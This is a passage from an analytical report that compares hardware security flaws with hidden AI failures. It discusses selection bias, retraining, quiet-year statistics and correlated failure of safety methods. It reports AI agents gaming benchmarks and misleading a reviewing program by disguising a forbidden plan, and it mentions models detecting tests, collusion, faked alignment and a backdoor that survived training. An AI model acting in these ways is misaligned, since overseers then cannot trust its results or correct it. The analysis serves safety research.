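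The norm is therefore a good way to decide which specific failures deserve repairs, but a poor test of whether a system is safe, because a missing demonstration may only mean that nobody has managed one yet.

### Remembered failures are a selected sample

Another objection is that people remember security failures and forget successes. Few people write about a company that was not attacked or a predicted danger that never appeared. Critics add that researchers who look for danger share this bias, so their examples make hidden flaws seem more common than they are.

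Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer can't show how often heavily tested technology fails, because they are in this report as examples of failure. Suppose 100 processor features are as old as speculative execution and two of them have a hidden class of flaw. The rate is 2%, but a person who hears only about those two will see a hidden flaw in every example.

This is the most damaging objection to drawing any numerical conclusion from the hardware record, such as that AI systems probably have hidden flaws because processors did. It is less of a problem for the claim that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because that claim requires only that some extensively tested systems with clean records turned out to have flaws.

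The count of successes is unreliable too. A survey in 2016 would have listed speculative execution as a success, because processors that used it had been on sale for about 20 years without a known attack. Some designs counted as successes today may also have undiscovered flaws.

To measure the rate of hidden flaws, researchers would have to choose a set of old hardware features without knowing which were flawed, search each one equally hard and publish every result, including the negative ones. A similar study of AI systems would be more directly useful.

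### Models can be retrained

Unlike a chip's circuits, which can't change after the chip leaves the factory, an AI model can be retrained. If retraining is quick and effective, undiscovered failures in the model matter less, because developers can remove each one soon after somebody finds it. Updates to kernels and microcode did protect many chips already in use, but they worked around the flaws and often slowed computers down.

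The best evidence that AI systems can be repaired quickly is from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures, including deception, prompt injection, invented facts and sycophancy (habitually agreeing with a user who is wrong).

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and the agent used the scores to choose its next method. The agents never saw the test questions. The measure of success on each benchmark was

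share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, closes 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark not disclosed to the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

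The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

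In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

These repairs were far quicker than redesigning a processor. But the agents started with failures that people had already found, named and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without benchmarks the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning they have no score to improve. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

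When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. If a repair needs several tests of the same failure to generalise, we have little reason to expect it to remove a different failure that nobody has tested. Repairing one failure can even make another worse. Researchers could study this by repairing nine of the ten failures and measuring whether the tenth gets better or worse.

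Adversarial training has had limited success, so retraining doesn't guarantee a fix either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Automated research could also produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next model safe. The risk is smaller for Chen and colleagues' ten failures, because benchmarks measured whether a repair had worked. It is greatest for failures that nobody knows how to measure, which are the ones this section is about.

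Being able to retrain an AI system shortens the time between discovering a failure and repairing it, but not the time before discovery, when the failure can already do damage.

### Where is the attacker?

In the hardware attacks, somebody deliberately searches for a sequence of operations that no ordinary program would produce. Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue gives an example of how much this matters. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

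10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^-2300

Someone testing a billion random inputs per second should not expect to see a failure before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the system may find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky concludes that the important thing is the search, whether or not an enemy carries it out.

Some AI failures, like the hardware flaws, need an outside attacker, who has to compute an adversarial example or write a prompt injection. But a developer can cause emergent misalignment by accident, with a badly chosen training set and no attacker involved. In such cases, the comparison with hardware security overstates how hard the failure is to find, since ordinary use may reveal it. The comparison may also understate the danger, because keeping attackers out would not help.

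Training is itself a search. It favours whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring. An AI agent can also search for such mistakes while it works, and Chen and colleagues found examples in their own experiment. Of 1,601 attempts by the agents to devise a method, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating:

- In 26 cases, the agent submitted an unchanged model again in the hope of a luckier score.
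- In 10, it created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals, for instance by describing a forbidden plan as something harmless.

Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only resubmission brought an agent into the top three, and it did so once. None of the repairs the researchers reported came from cheating. The attempts are evidence that an AI system can look for gaps in the rules people set for it, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

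Nothing in a processor searches for ways to leak data. If an AI system does search for weaknesses, rare failures matter more than they do in hardware, because the system may steer towards situations that random testing would almost never reach. Test results also become less reliable, because the system might behave differently when it detects a test, which some AI models can do and a memory chip can't. When Chen and colleagues repaired larger models, they rejected any method that made a model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

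Yudkowsky proposes designing systems whose safety doesn't depend on winning this contest. For example, a system could wait for a person's approval before it uses a new ability, so that nobody has to notice the danger in time and stop it. This removes one assumption but relies on others, such as that the system can recognise when an ability is new.

### What quiet years can show

The longer people use a system without finding a new class of failure, the safer it seems. A short calculation shows how much reassurance years without such a discovery give under favourable assumptions.

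Suppose that researchers discover new flaw classes at a constant but unknown rate of λ per year. The chance of no discovery in t years is then e^(−λt). Suppose also that, before looking at the record, an observer considers every value of λ equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After t quiet years, the observer gives each value a weight proportional to e^(−λt), so high rates now seem unlikely. The chance of s more quiet years is the average of e^(−λs) under these weights:

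∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. About 22 years passed between the first personal computers with speculative execution and the disclosure of Spectre. With t = 22, the chance of one more quiet year is 22/23, or 96%, and the chance of 22 more is 22/44, or 50%. Even on these assumptions, a long clean record is reassuring in the short term but has only an even chance of lasting as long again.

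The result depends on the prior. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, which puts more weight on low rates, changes the formula to √(t / (t + s)) and raises the chance of another 22 quiet years to 71%. We can't tell from the record alone which prior is better.

The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. An observer who made this calculation at the start of January 2018 would have given a 96% chance that no such flaw would be announced that year, and the manufacturers announced Spectre and Meltdown within days. One surprise doesn't refute a 96% forecast, but the calculation treated every year alike, even though far more people with the right tools were looking for flaws by 2017 than in most of the previous 20 years.

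A constant rate of discovery per unit of effort is a more reasonable assumption. If E is the total search effort so far and F is the effort still to come, the chance of finding nothing during F is E / (E + F). The table uses invented effort figures, measured in years of one researcher's work. Every row covers 22 calendar years without a discovery.

| Search effort in the past 22 years | Effort in the next year | Chance that the next year is quiet |
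|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 96% |
| 22 | 20 | 52% |
| 2.2 | 20 | 10% |

The same absence of reported flaws can therefore justify anything from strong confidence to strong doubt, depending on how hard people searched, and nobody recorded how much effort went into attacking speculative execution before 2017. The effort spent searching for flaws in AI systems may change even faster. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. An hour of an agent's work may accomplish less than an hour of a person's, but at such prices a company could greatly expand its search within months.

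The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. DRAM went on sale in 1970, so in 2010 an observer could have counted 40 years without such an attack and estimated a 40/44, or 91%, chance of four more. Rowhammer, which became public in 2014, was possible because the cells had changed. AI developers replace their models much more often than memory manufacturers change their production process, and a clean record for one model may be weak evidence about the next.

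A correct forecast of years without discoveries would not show that a system has no flaws, because the formula predicts only discoveries. If nobody searches, a badly flawed system can go indefinitely without one. A developer who wants to use a clean record as evidence should report how many people and agents searched, what they tried, and how often they found flaws planted as a check.

### Do safety methods fail together?

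Many AI developers accept that no single safety method is reliable and combine several. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail independently, as Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show with a simple example. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1^10 = 10^-10

or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, and nine of the methods add nothing.

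A little dependence between the methods removes most of the benefit. Suppose each of the ten methods fails 10% of the time, and in 1% of cases a shared cause makes them all fail. If they otherwise fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, or 100 million times higher than with full independence. An undiscovered class of failure could be such a shared cause. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a lock with seven hidden keys, arguing that an attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to get the rest.

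Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They judged how each would cope with seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety.
- A system's abilities are extreme or increase suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems cooperate against their supervisors.
- Something causes emergent misalignment.
- Checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
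- Models behave dangerously in situations unlike their training.

| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person chooses the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
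| Representation engineering | Developers adjust a model's internal patterns for ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a model learns from the results | 2 |

The first three methods are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only clear weakness they share is dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

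The counts are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The counts also don't entirely match their discussion. In their table, iterated amplification has no problem with deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four.

Dung and Mai also cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training together failed to remove a backdoor from a language model. All three methods failed on the same problem, although they look like separate layers of protection.

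The defences against Spectre variant 2 had a similar weakness. Trujillo and Yan found that most of them "share the same underlying assumptions", although they look different. In TONTOU, they caused wrong predictions despite three different defences by exploiting the same gap between cleaning a prediction and using it.

Trujillo and Yan could see the assumption the defences shared because researchers had already spent years breaking them one by one. AI developers have fewer examples to compare, and Dung and Mai's list covers only conditions that somebody has already thought of, so it can't show directly whether two methods share an unknown weakness. Developers could collect better evidence by testing every safety method against each newly discovered failure and publishing which methods failed together.
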